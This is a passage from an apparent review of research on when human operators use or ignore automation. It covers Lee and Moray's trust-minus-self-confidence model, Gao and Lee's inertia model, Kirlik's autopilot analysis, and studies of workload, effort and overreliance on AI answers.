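Drzakowski's airport-screening experiment offers a way to check whether people make that comparison. The 253 students used the optional automatic screener more if they trusted it more or liked it more. Self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability to do the task, had no significant effect on use, and neither did conscientiousness, extraversion or the wish to reduce mental effort.

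If students had compared the machine with themselves, the effect of trust should have depended on their self-belief. Drzakowski tested for this interaction and found no significant effect. The students seem to have considered their opinion of the machine without comparing it with themselves. That conclusion is tentative, because experiments often miss interactions of this kind, and students' general belief in their ability is a poor substitute for their estimate of how many knives they will find.

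The effect of liking is harder to defend as rational, because a pleasant machine is no better at finding knives than an unpleasant one. Students may have liked the screener because it worked well, in which case liking would be a rough guide to performance. They may also have enjoyed using it, which would be a legitimate reason to use it in an experiment but a poor one at an airport. Drzakowski's findings show who used the screener, but not how many of those users would have scored better without it.

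It is unclear whether people refuse automation because it is a machine. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues also gave participants an X-ray screening task, with advice from both an automated aid and what participants believed was another person. They found high disuse of both. Participants could take advice on one image and ignore it on the next, so they were not making a straight choice between two scores. Even so, a general preference for one's own judgement would explain the disuse of both advisors better than a dislike of automation. It would also fit the soldier experiments, where students expected the machine to do much better than another person but chose to rely on themselves after working with it.

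*(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether experience of using an aid leads to better choices. Participants collected evidence about the movement patterns of ships with the help of a machine-learning aid. At first, they had to collect a large amount of evidence and use the aid often. Afterwards, they could decide how much evidence to collect and when to switch the aid on.

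Once participants could choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but they performed better than on trials without the aid. If the required level of use was close to the best one, as the study's title implies, they were still underusing the aid and getting only part of its benefit. Some of the drop might have been reasonable if collecting more evidence took effort they preferred to save.

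The requirement to use the aid also gave participants experience with it, which operators who prefer manual control might otherwise never get. Patton and colleagues suggest that a short period of good practice may be a feasible way to train people who want to keep control of the decision. Comparing these results with unaided trials cannot show how much of the improvement came from this early experience and how much from having the aid. Separating the two would require a second group with the same aid and the same freedom to choose, but no requirement to use the aid at the start.

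## How far do trust and self-confidence explain the choice?

Plant operators choose repeatedly during their work, whereas the students who turned down a better detector chose only once, after all the work was done. Experience can change operators' opinions of both the machine and themselves. According to one widely cited explanation, operators use the automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise work by hand.

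The comparison between trust and self-confidence explains part of an operator's choice to use automation. An operator tends to use automation more when their trust in it rises relative to their self-confidence. But differences in trust between operators are of little help in predicting who will use a machine more, and an operator's self-confidence often doesn't match their skill.

### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

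In Lee and Moray's simulated orange-juice plant, operators had to heat the juice enough to make it safe without spoiling it. The researchers introduced faults, some brief and some continuous, and compared the operators' ratings with their choices of control.

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), describes four experiments with a plant of this kind. In the first, a fault's effect on trust was spread over several trials. This gradual response is reasonable if operators can't tell from one bad trial whether the controller has broken or only failed briefly. But if the controller has broken for good, operators go on trusting it for too long. In the fourth experiment, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted.

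*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with a simulated process plant, in which trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This can be rational, because a pump that overshoots its target and then corrects itself may do no harm at the time but still gives the operator evidence of how it might behave later.

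Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Operators therefore seem to judge particular machines, as they should if the machines differ in quality. They used automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it. *The dynamics of trust* reports two other process-control experiments, which compared automation with human partners. In one, trust was related to task allocation in the same way for both, but less strongly for human partners.

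### Trust minus self-confidence

In Lee's second experiment, operators' allocation of control corresponded to their trust and self-confidence taken together. Lee and Moray expressed the relationship as an equation:

A(t) = φ × A(t − 1) + b × [T(t) − S(t)] + c × I + e(t)

A(t) is the share of time the operator spends in automatic control on the current trial, and A(t − 1) is the share on the previous trial. T is trust in the automatic controller, and S is self-confidence in manual control. I is individual bias, the operator's standing preference for one kind of control, and e(t) is the part of A(t) that the other terms don't explain. φ, b and c are the weights on past use, the difference between trust and self-confidence, and individual bias, respectively.

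To illustrate the equation with invented values, suppose φ is 0.6, b is 4 and the operator's bias adds 20 percentage points. If trust exceeds self-confidence by 3 points on a ten-point scale, use settles at 80 per cent. A fault then immediately reduces trust to 3 points below self-confidence, but use falls over several trials. It drops to 56 per cent on the next trial (0.6 × 80 − 12 + 20), then to 42 per cent and 33 per cent, and eventually settles at 20 per cent.

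Lee reports that the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. This can't all be attributed to trust and self-confidence, because the model also includes past use and individual bias. An operator who picked a mode at random on the first trial and never changed it would be perfectly predictable from past use alone. The model as a whole describes these operators well, but the percentages don't show how much worse it would do without the trust and self-confidence ratings.

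Lee's third experiment supports the model in two ways. The model described operators' behaviour under different fault conditions, so its fit did not depend on one pattern of breakdowns. The biases also matched operators' stated attitudes towards automation in general, which would not be expected if they only absorbed unexplained differences.

### Why operators stay in one mode

The past-use term in Lee and Moray's equation represents inertia, the tendency to keep using the current mode. Inertia also appears when operators can choose among several levels of automation. Patton cites a 2016 study by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which people tended to choose one level and stick with it. In a 1995 study by Harris and colleagues, however, people who had trained for seven hours changed levels more often than newcomers, partly because practice had made switching less demanding. This suggests that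 some inertia comes from the effort of switching. Sauer and Chavaillaz found in 2018 that operators who changed levels more often usually performed worse, but struggling may also lead operators to change levels more.

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) modeled how inertia arises. They started from decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference builds up as a person's attention moves between the possible results of a choice. The person acts once the preference passes a threshold.

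In their introductory example, either the automation or manual control will fail. If the automation fails, automatic control loses 500 points and manual control gains 200. If manual control fails, automatic control gains 500 points and manual control loses 200. With a 30 per cent chance that the automation is the one to fail, automatic control has an expected value of 200 points and manual control −80. Decision field theory, however, weights each event by how much attention the person gives it. An operator who has just seen a spectacular automation failure might give that event 60 per cent of their attention. Automatic control would then seem to be worth −100 points and manual control 40, so the operator would choose manual control, even though its expected value is 280 points lower.

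Gao and Lee extended the theory to operators who choose repeatedly. In their model, an operator holds a belief about how capable the machine is and another about their own capability. When the operator can see how the machine is doing, the belief moves part of the way towards the machine's true capability, and it moves faster if the display is clear. When the operator can't see this, the belief drifts back towards what they thought at the start. Trust then follows belief with a delay:

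T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + ε(n)

T(n) is trust at step n, B(n) is the belief about the machine, s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly trust catches up with that belief, and ε(n) is random variation. Self-confidence follows the belief about manual control in the same way. The operator's preference is trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches to automatic control when this preference rises above a threshold, θ, and back to manual control when it falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator keeps using the current mode.

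For example, suppose an operator is using a machine whose capability is 80 out of 100, and their trust in it is also 80. Their self-confidence stays at 65, which is also their true capability. Let s be 0.2 and the threshold 10, and ignore random variation. If the machine's capability suddenly falls to 40 and the operator notices at once, trust falls over five steps to 72, 66, 60, 56 and 53. The preference passes −10 only at the fifth step, so the operator takes over then, although manual control was better from the first step.

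If a technician then restores the machine to 80 and the operator can see this while working by hand, the operator's trust takes eight steps to rise enough for them to switch back. If the operator can see the machine's quality only while using it, they may never switch back. For an operator whose initial belief was 70, trust would drift towards 70, which is only 5 points above self-confidence and below the threshold for switching, so they would keep working by hand even though the machine is 15 points better than they are.

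Gao and Lee give a photocopier's automatic sorter as an example of a machine that a person can judge only by using it. As with the pump controller described earlier, the obvious remedy is to try it occasionally.

The delay can be rational. If a machine's results vary by chance between trials, an operator who reacted fully to every result would keep switching for no reason. Averaging over recent trials avoids this, and a threshold makes sense when switching takes effort. The right amount of delay depends on how noisy the results are and how often the machine really changes. Gao and Lee's model can reproduce the inertia found in experiments, but this doesn't show that operators delayed by the right amount.

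A more recent experiment casts some doubt on whether trust follows a machine's reliability at all once people have formed a first impression. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes participants who received immediate feedback while an aid's reliability changed from block to block. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust did not follow the later changes and fell in both groups. For such participants, the belief used in Gao and Lee's model would be wrong even after the delay had passed.

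### Strong within a person, weak between people

On average, people who trust automation use it only slightly more than people who distrust it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and concluded that the correlation across people was quite low. In the earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, the average correlation was 0.15, as mentioned at the start.

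The lowest correlation comes from Lee and Moray's 1992 data. Patton lists three correlations from that experiment, all in a group of 18 people and all negative (−0.23, −0.18 and −0.17), so the operators who trusted the automation more used it slightly less. For Muir and Moray's experiments, Patton lists −0.16 and 0.71, each from six people. Only the 0.71 fits the "high positive correlation" that Muir and Moray report.

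Only six of the 25 correlations in Patton's list concern the decision to switch automation on. Their average, weighted by sample size, is about 0.04, which is practically no relationship, but they come from only 53 different people. Chance has a large effect on correlations in groups this small. The correlation of −0.23 in 18 people is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.63 and 0.27, and the correlation of 0.71 in six people is compatible with a true value slightly below zero.

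Trust can affect how much each person uses automation even if the true correlation between trust and use across people is zero or negative. The table shows three imaginary operators before and after a repair that raises everyone's trust by 2 points. Each operator's use of automation is 50 per cent, plus 10 percentage points for every point by which their trust exceeds their self-confidence.

| Operator | Self-confidence | Trust before repair | Use before repair | Trust after repair | Use after repair |
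|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 70% | 6 | 90% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 50% | 8 | 70% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 30% | 10 | 50% |

Each of the three operators uses the automation more when they trust it more. But at either time, the correlation between trust and use across operators is −1, because those who trust the automation most are even more confident in themselves. Real operators could show a milder version of this pattern if some people give high ratings to everything, or if familiarity with the plant increases both trust and self-confidence. Individual differences in bias could also hide the effect of trust.

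An investigator who wants to know whether trust affects use should therefore follow the same people as their trust changes, as Lee did. Even then, the change in trust may not cause the change in use. A fault that lowers an operator's trust also makes the plant run badly, and the operator might take over because of what they see on the gauges, regardless of how much trust they later report. Use can also affect trust. According to Patton, Sheridan suggested in 1989 that depending on automation makes people trust it more, because they want to trust what they depend on.

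Experiments that change a machine's reliability, or what people believe about it, give a little more evidence. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Patton also cites a 2021 experiment by Bowden and colleagues that manipulated only people's beliefs about reliability. Trust and dependence both rose with believed reliability, which makes it harder to argue that operators simply react to faults. Their opinion of the machine also affects what they do, although the result does not separate the effect of trust from that of the belief behind it.

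A US Army study looked for the connection in professional aviators and did not find it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 aviators who had flown an average of almost 2,200 hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators monitored a system, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task, and a prompt sometimes suggested doing so. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

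Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how long they used it. They used it about equally at the two levels of reliability. Scores were about one point higher with each extra 10 per cent of time the automation was on. Aviators who switched it on unprompted tended to leave it on longer than those who followed a prompt.

These results do not rule out a link between trust and use. A study of 17 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation across people only if the true correlation is about 0.63 or higher. The researchers would have needed roughly 350 aviators to have the same chance of detecting Patton's average of 0.15. Ranes and colleagues list the small sample as a limitation. Repeated ratings can reveal changes within each person, but four short trials gave trust little time to change.

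The researchers also did not measure self-confidence, so they could not test the comparison that Lee and Moray proposed. An aviator who trusted the automation but did not use it, because they were even more confident in their own flying, would count as evidence against the importance of trust despite behaving as the model predicts. The similar use at 70 and 90 per cent reliability is also hard to interpret. If the aviators would have managed less than 70 per cent on their own with four tasks to do at once, they had no reason to use the more reliable automation more. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough.

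### Testing the comparison

Patton's first experiment measured both trust and self-confidence in a much larger group. She recruited 155 undergraduates and excluded five. The students watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full, while also matching packages by their codes. An aid could signal a full truck by displaying "DISPATCH" in large red letters. Patton gives its reliability as 86 per cent, with one missed truck and one false alarm in 15 trials. After working with and without the aid, the students twice decided whether to have it on for the next block.

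Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than those who chose it once or twice, and those two groups gave similar ratings of trust. Self-confidence was highest among students who never chose the aid and lowest among those who chose it twice. The difference between the two ratings separated the groups best, but the students' choices still left most of its variation unexplained. As estimated from Patton's test results, the choices accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in trust, 10 per cent in self-confidence and 14 per cent in the difference between them.

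Patton concludes that the difference is one of the main drivers of use in this task. The timing of the ratings weakens that conclusion. She asked for them only after the block in which students had acted on their choice, to avoid prompting them to think about trust. Students who had just used the aid may have come to trust it through using it, and those who had just worked without it may have gained confidence from doing so. Asking half the students before the choice and half afterwards would show how much this matters.

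The students also did not follow the simple rule of using automation only when trust exceeds self-confidence. Their average trust was about 5.4 out of 10 and their average self-confidence about 6.4, yet between 55 and 60 per cent switched the aid on, so many of them probably used it while rating themselves higher. This could be sensible, because the students still had to dispatch the truck themselves. They were choosing between working alone and working with an alert, and an alert can help even someone who would perform better than the aid alone. A 6 for trust and a 6 for self-confidence also may not represent the same expected performance. The ratings can therefore show that people use automation more as trust rises relative to self-confidence, but not exactly where they ought to switch.

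The order in which students experienced the two modes also affected their choices. Those who had first worked by hand chose the aid more often than those who had started with it, although the average difference between trust and self-confidence, which is supposed to explain the choice, was almost the same in both groups. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the aid more obvious.

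Patton also reviews earlier studies of order, which disagree with each other. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) found that operators were more self-confident if they had worked manually before using automation, which should make them use it less. De Vries and colleagues (2003) gave people a route-planning task with an optional aid and found that trust was lower relative to self-confidence when people had started with the automation. That should make those who started by hand use it more, as Patton's students did. Like Lee and Moray, De Vries and colleagues found that people used automation more when their trust was higher relative to their self-confidence.

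The clearest evidence against the comparison comes from an experiment with an aid that was always present. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to act as quality inspectors and sort out faulty products by the length of bars on a screen. The students gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and their points were tickets in a cash lottery. Half worked with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, and half with one that was right 70 per cent. The researchers had adjusted the pictures so that an unaided person would be right about 80 per cent of the time, between the accuracy of the two systems.

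Students who trusted the system more relied on it more, but their self-confidence had no effect. If they had been comparing trust with self-confidence, those with more self-confidence should have relied on the system less. The students also made both kinds of error, relying too little on the better system and relying on the worse one when the researchers had expected them to ignore it. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in the better system and their use of it, but did not reduce their use of the worse one.

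Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the misuse and disuse did not come from comparing trust with confidence. They suggest that the students treated the system as a teammate and divided the work with it, without deciding who was responsible for what. This would explain why people gave some weight to an aid regardless of its quality.

The result is weaker evidence against Lee and Moray's model than it first appears. Students saw the system's assessment of every product and could combine it with their own judgement. Even a less accurate aid can improve a person's decisions if it makes different mistakes from theirs, so the students may have been right to make some use of the worse system. An operator who must either hand over a pump completely or keep control of it has a stronger reason to compare the two options. The researchers also measured confidence with a single question on a five-point scale,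 which may have been too coarse to reveal a modest effect. The airport-screening experiment described earlier also found no effect of self-efficacy, but Gao and Lee distinguish self-efficacy, a lasting trait, from self-confidence, which changes from moment to moment.

### Right comparison, wrong numbers

A rational operator would compare trust with self-confidence if the two ratings were estimates of the chance of success and only accuracy mattered. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh found that the machine's reliability affected trust but not self-confidence, which is also reasonable because a better machine does not make the operator any better at working by hand.

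Operators can misjudge the automation and, especially, their own ability. Patton reports Riley's 1995 finding that self-confidence influenced the use of automation but did not accurately reflect competence at the task. In de Vries and colleagues' study, people who did worse by hand were no more likely to choose the aid. When Patton made her students' second task harder, their accuracy in dispatching trucks fell from 63 to 57 per cent, but their self-confidence did not change significantly. In her second experiment, in which 50 people tried to identify a hostile ship, the correlation between unaided accuracy and use of the aid was 0.007.

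Wiczorek and Meyer's comparison of trust and confidence is unusually direct because they asked about both on matching scales. The students trusted the better system about as much as they were confident in their own decisions, although the system was significantly better than they were at telling good products from faulty ones. A student who relied on these ratings would have had little reason to prefer either the system or their own judgment.

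An operator can thus reason correctly and still choose the wrong option because of an appraisal error, such as misjudging their own accuracy. For example, an operator may correctly judge that a machine is right 85 per cent of the time. If the operator is right 75 per cent of the time but believes the figure is 90 per cent, they will work by hand and lose 10 percentage points of accuracy. Another operator, who is right 85 per cent of the time but believes the figure is 70 per cent, will hand the job to a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time.

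Some operators work by hand for reasons other than misjudging their own skill. In Patton's ship experiment, some people had high trust in the aid and low self-confidence but never switched it on. Lee and Moray's equation can account for them only through individual bias, which describes an operator's preference for manual control but does not explain it.

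## Do operators count effort and workload as costs?

As the earlier examples showed, when setting up a machine or checking its output takes enough work, it can be rational to leave the machine off even if it is more accurate, or to accept its output unchecked. In experiments, people respond to effort, at least when checking an AI's answers. But effort can't plausibly explain every refusal to use a better machine, and few researchers have measured how much it matters to the people choosing.

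### An autopilot that took too long to engage

Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, tried to explain why nobody had used an autopilot as its designers intended. In a laboratory simulation, crews flew a scout helicopter over 100 square miles of partly forested country for 30 minutes at a time and typed commands to four other helicopters. They scored points by engaging enemy craft and bringing cargo back to base. Kirlik analysed the five one-person crews, in which the same person had to fly the scout and command the other helicopters.

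To use the autopilot, the pilot placed a cursor on a map and pressed a button. The autopilot then steered around the trees, but it flew at no more than 75 per cent of the top manual speed and burned more fuel. If a pilot flying by hand turned away to type, the helicopter coasted to a stop. The experimenters therefore expected people to fly by hand most of the time and to engage the autopilot whenever they had to type.

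None of the five did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two used both modes, but they were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times.

Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and most typing sessions lasted 5 to 15 seconds, so a pilot could spend twice as long setting up the autopilot as typing. Some commands were also urgent, and delaying one made the crew more likely to lose a helicopter for the rest of the session.

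Kirlik worked out the best policy using a Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves between states, the operator's choices affect which state comes next, and each state earns points at a certain rate. The helicopter model has four states, because the pilot is using either manual or automatic control and either has a command to type or doesn't. The autopilot earns 1 point per second, whether or not the pilot is typing. Manual flight earns M points per second, but nothing while the pilot types. If a command is waiting, every second spent engaging the autopilot loses P points. Kirlik assumed that typing sessions lasted 10 seconds on average, that 40 seconds passed between them, and that disengaging the autopilot took 1 second.

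For example, if M is 1.4, the pilot flies 40 per cent better than the autopilot. A pilot who always flies by hand earns 56 points in an average cycle of 50 seconds, or 1.12 per second. A pilot who engages the autopilot for every typing session earns the same 56 points by hand and another 10 while typing, but each cycle is longer. If engaging takes 8 seconds, roughly the time it took in the experiment, the pilot earns 66 points in 59 seconds, also about 1.12 per second. If each second of delay also loses the pilot 5 points, the total falls to 26 points per cycle, or 0.44 per second.

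| Policy when M is 1.4 | Time to engage | Points lost per second of delay | Points earned per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always autopilot | Not relevant | Not relevant | 1.00 |
| Always manual | Not relevant | Not relevant | 1.12 |
| Autopilot only when typing | 1 second | 0 | 1.27 |
| Autopilot only when typing | 8 seconds | 0 | 1.12 |
| Autopilot only when typing | 1 second | 5 | 1.17 |
| Autopilot only when typing | 8 seconds | 5 | 0.44 |

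The designers' policy is best if the autopilot takes a second to engage, but it works very badly if engaging takes 8 seconds and the commands are urgent. In that case, the pilot should choose one mode and stay in it. Manual control is better if the pilot flies more than 25 per cent better than the autopilot, because manual flight earns points for only four-fifths of the time. Otherwise, the pilot should leave the autopilot on. If the autopilot flies at least as well as the pilot, using it is always best, however long it takes to engage.

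Kirlik concluded that the three people who stayed almost entirely in one mode may have been acting appropriately. The two who changed modes may also have had a good reason, because the map cursor was too coarse to guide the helicopter up to a piece of cargo. They seemed to fly by hand more consistently when they needed that precision, although Kirlik could not determine from the data why they switched.

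The model shows that leaving an aid unused can be rational, but it is weaker evidence that these five people were rational, because Kirlik built it after seeing what they did. In the model, always using the autopilot or never using it can be rational, depending on the pilot's skill, and Kirlik tried a range of values for skill instead of estimating it for each person. A stronger test would be to shorten the engagement time to one second and see whether the same people began to switch when they had to type.

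The drawback of engaging the autopilot in this model is lost time and delayed commands, so even a pilot who didn't mind the extra work would have reason to avoid it. Kirlik's published article, *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* (1993), makes the general point that an aid removes some demands on the operator but creates new ones, such as programming, engaging and disengaging it. In the report's example, a computer can multiply 28 by 34 far faster than a person can, but writing a program to do it would take longer than working out the answer by hand.

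### Harder tasks and the decision to switch on

If operators count effort as a cost, they should depend on automation more when a task gets harder, provided that the automation can handle the harder task and is easy to use. Researchers often describe this in terms of workload, the mental resources a task requires relative to those the operator has available. Automating one task can leave more resources for others. In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995) gave people several tasks at once. When a tracking task was automated, people reported lower workload, managed resources better, and monitored more accurately but more slowly.

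People tend to depend more on an always-present aid when the task is harder. Patton cites four studies that found this, although two newer studies suggest the opposite. Believing that a task is hard may be enough to produce the effect. In a 2010 experiment by Schwark and colleagues, people agreed with an automated system more often after the researchers told them a trial would be difficult, whether or not it was.

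Early studies of discretionary automation, however, found that task difficulty didn't affect whether people switched it on. Patton reports this result from Riley, from Lee and Moray, and from a 1995 study by Harris and colleagues, but doubts that it settles the question. Riley changed so many things at once that their effects were hard to separate, and the study by Harris and colleagues had only 10 participants. If each participant worked at both levels of difficulty, that study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the average change in use was about as large as the standard deviation of the changes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

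The difference between the two kinds of automation may also be real. An operator who is short of time can save effort immediately by accepting an answer that an aid has already given. Discretionary automation, such as an autopilot, requires some extra work first, when the operator has the least time for it. The same wish to save effort could therefore make operators depend more on an always-present aid without affecting their use of an autopilot.

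Patton's truck-dispatching experiment, described earlier, was large enough to test difficulty again. She made the accompanying package-matching task harder by using codes with similar-looking letters, and matching accuracy fell from 93 to 81 per cent. Students rated their workload slightly higher, at 3.55 instead of 3.33 on a five-point scale. The proportion who switched on the dispatching aid was 55 per cent in one condition and 60 per cent in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

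A rational student had little reason to respond much more strongly. The aid could have saved some glances at the truck, but a student who knew it sometimes missed a truck might have kept looking anyway.

Operators who choose among several levels of automation also seem to pay little attention to its reliability. According to Patton, Chavaillaz and colleagues found in 2016 that reliability did not affect which level people chose, even though one option was no automation. In three later studies, members of the same group found that reliability affected complacency but not the preferred level. In the route-planning study by de Vries and colleagues, however, people used the aid more when it was more reliable.

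The effort of changing levels may explain the results with several levels. But if operators mainly wanted to save effort, those who found the work more demanding would probably have used more automation. Patton reports that Chavaillaz and colleagues found no correlation between workload ratings and use. Operators may also have had no reason to change levels if even the less reliable version was better than working by hand.

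### Two experiments with hostile ships

Patton's second experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty people each moved a ship around a screen containing 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships and tried to work out which one was hostile. The hostile ship was either hunting the participant's ship or shadowing its movements. Participants had to make at least six moves before answering and could make up to 35, with at least a second between moves. A machine-learning aid outlined suspicious ships in yellow, or in red when its confidence was higher.

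Participants worked without the aid for four blocks of trials and with it for the next four. In the last two blocks, they chose on each trial whether to switch it on. They correctly identified both the ship and its behaviour in 26 per cent of trials without the aid and 43 per cent with it. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since everyone worked without the aid first.

Participants' accuracy fell from 46 per cent with five ships to 24 per cent with 20. They switched on the aid in 52 per cent of trials with five ships and 63 per cent with 20.

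This is weak evidence that difficulty affects use. The differences across all four levels were not statistically significant. Patton then compared only the easiest and hardest levels, and that difference was just significant (p = 0.03), but four levels allow six such comparisons, so one result of this size is not very surprising. The aid also performed worse with more ships. By the end of a trial, the ships it highlighted included the hostile one 89 per cent of the time with five ships but only 62 per cent with 20. Participants who noticed this had a reason to trust the aid less in the harder trials, which may have offset some of the increase in use.

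It is harder to explain why participants so often left the aid off. It was off at the start of every trial, so they had to switch it on each time, but that takes little effort compared with moving a ship and watching up to 20 others. Participants may also have found the coloured outlines distracting, since Patton suggests that people doing this task have trouble taking in extra information. If so, they were avoiding the effort of using the aid's output.

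In her third experiment, Patton used a wider range of difficulty and found a much larger effect. She analysed data from 86 people, who worked with 2, 15 or 28 ships and rated the difficulty and their workload on five-point scales.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with and without the aid combined | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Perceived workload | 2.59 | 3.15 | 3.23 |
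| Trials with the aid switched on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid and perceived difficulty both rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships, and neither changed much between 15 and 28. In her summary of the experiment, Patton states that perceived workload influenced use. The averages fit that conclusion, but most of her other results do not support it.

Patton designed the experiment to change how hard the task seemed without changing the task. Half the participants saw 2 ships before they saw 15, which should have made 15 seem like a lot, and the other half saw 28 ships first. But the two groups gave 15 ships similar difficulty ratings, 3.97 and 4.15, and the small difference was in the opposite direction to her prediction. They also used the aid about equally in their first choice with 15 ships, in 73 and 80 per cent of trials. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when only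 perceived difficulty changes.

Patton then tested which measures predicted use of the aid when she considered them together. The number of ships and self-confidence did, but perceived workload and perceived difficulty did not, even when she left the number of ships out of the analysis. Her estimate implies that each extra ship multiplied the odds of using the aid by about 1.06, so 13 extra ships would roughly double them.

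The ratings may be poor measures of effort. People gave them from memory after a block of trials. One person's 4 may also represent the same effort as another person's 3, which would hide a relationship within each person, as can happen with ratings of trust. Even so, if felt effort explains when people use automation, direct ratings of effort should predict that use better than these did.

Increasing the number of ships from 2 to 15 also made participants less accurate and lowered their self-confidence from 3.31 to 2.43. Someone who cared only about accuracy might therefore still have wanted more help with 15 ships. Patton's accuracy figures combine trials with and without the aid, so they don't show how much it helped at each number of ships. To isolate effort, an experimenter would have to make the task more tiring without making people less accurate at it.

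In the later ship-identification study by Patton and colleagues, participants used the aid less once it became optional, and they also collected less evidence than their training had required. Effort is a plausible reason for collecting less evidence, since in Patton's earlier version of the task participants gathered it by moving their own ship, and every extra move took at least a second. Effort is a less convincing reason for leaving the aid off, unless participants found its output tiring to use. Their overall use of the aid may therefore reflect both a sensible saving of time and ordinary disuse.

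Participants in all these ship experiments had only one task, so they had little else to do with any attention the aid freed. Patton points out that even drivers who are confident in their own driving may turn on automation so they can eat breakfast on the way to work. Single-task experiments can therefore underestimate how much operators value saved effort in everyday use.

### The effort of checking an AI's answer

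To avoid effort, people may accept automation's mistakes as well as leave it unused. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied people who received an AI's answer to every problem and decided whether to accept it. They defined overreliance as agreeing with the AI when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers attributed this to biases in human thinking.

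Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. An explanation will encourage checking only if it makes checking easier. They note that in one earlier experiment, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed calories for each ingredient. Judging the ingredients was about as much work as judging the meal. In another experiment, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as answering the reading-comprehension question without it.

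For example, suppose a person expects to lose 3 points on average by accepting an AI's answer unchecked. In an easy problem, checking takes effort worth 1 point with or without an explanation, so the person should check either way. In a hard problem, checking takes effort worth 6 points without an explanation but 1 point with one, so the person should check only if there is an explanation. The explanation therefore reduces overreliance only in the hard problem.

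The researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In the first study, people solving easy mazes accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. When the mazes were harder, people who had explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than those without them. In the next two studies, explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more.

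The fourth study, with 114 people, varied the payment for a correct answer. Higher payments reduced overreliance, which suggests that at least some people had been accepting wrong answers because checking wasn't worth the effort. Cornelius, by contrast, found that rewards had no effect on simulated firing decisions. Money may have mattered more to participants than a few credit points. Participants in the maze study could also use extra effort to trace the path and check the AI's answer, whereas Cornelius's participants saw a soldier for less than a second and could not look again.

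Overreliance is also a more informative measure here than in the soldier experiments, because people can check the answer. Someone who accepts a wrong exit could usually have found the error by working through the maze. Accepting it could still be rational if the time was worth more to them than the payment. The results show that people respond to effort and reward in the right direction, but they don't show whether people check as often as they should.

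The same reasoning may account for the result of the 2026 experiment described earlier, in which explanations helped people accept correct advice but not override incorrect advice. The explanations may have made the AI more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. Testing this would require measuring how long people took to check an answer with each kind of explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also reinterpret, in terms of effort, an experiment that used "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think before accepting an AI's answer. One made people wait to see the AI's explanation. The features reduced overreliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. The features take away the option of accepting an answer with little effort, but they don't necessarily make it easier to tell whether the answer is right.

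### Measuring effort separately from the choice

Researchers could use effort to explain almost any decision if they were free to assume how much of it people felt. If an operator left a machine off, they could say that using it seemed more tiring than doing the task without it, and if the operator left it on, they could say the reverse. To make the explanation testable, they must measure effort independently of the choice.

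Kirlik faced a version of this problem. The time needed to engage the autopilot was easy to measure, but the harm from delaying a command was not, so Kirlik suggests treating the values of P as little more than an ordering from less to more urgent. Kirlik defends such estimates by arguing that designers would otherwise have to rely on intuition or expensive simulations. That is a good reason to use the model when designing an autopilot, but the model is less helpful for judging whether a particular pilot was rational, because a different value of P can change which policy is best.

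In their fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated the monetary value of effort by adapting a method called cognitive effort discounting, in which people usually choose between a demanding task for more money and an easier one for less. Researchers adjust the payments until a person finds the two equally attractive, then use the difference to estimate how much pay that person would give up to avoid the extra effort. The 76 participants valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder. These values came from separate choices about money, so they provide evidence for the effort explanation without relying on how often people accepted wrong answers.

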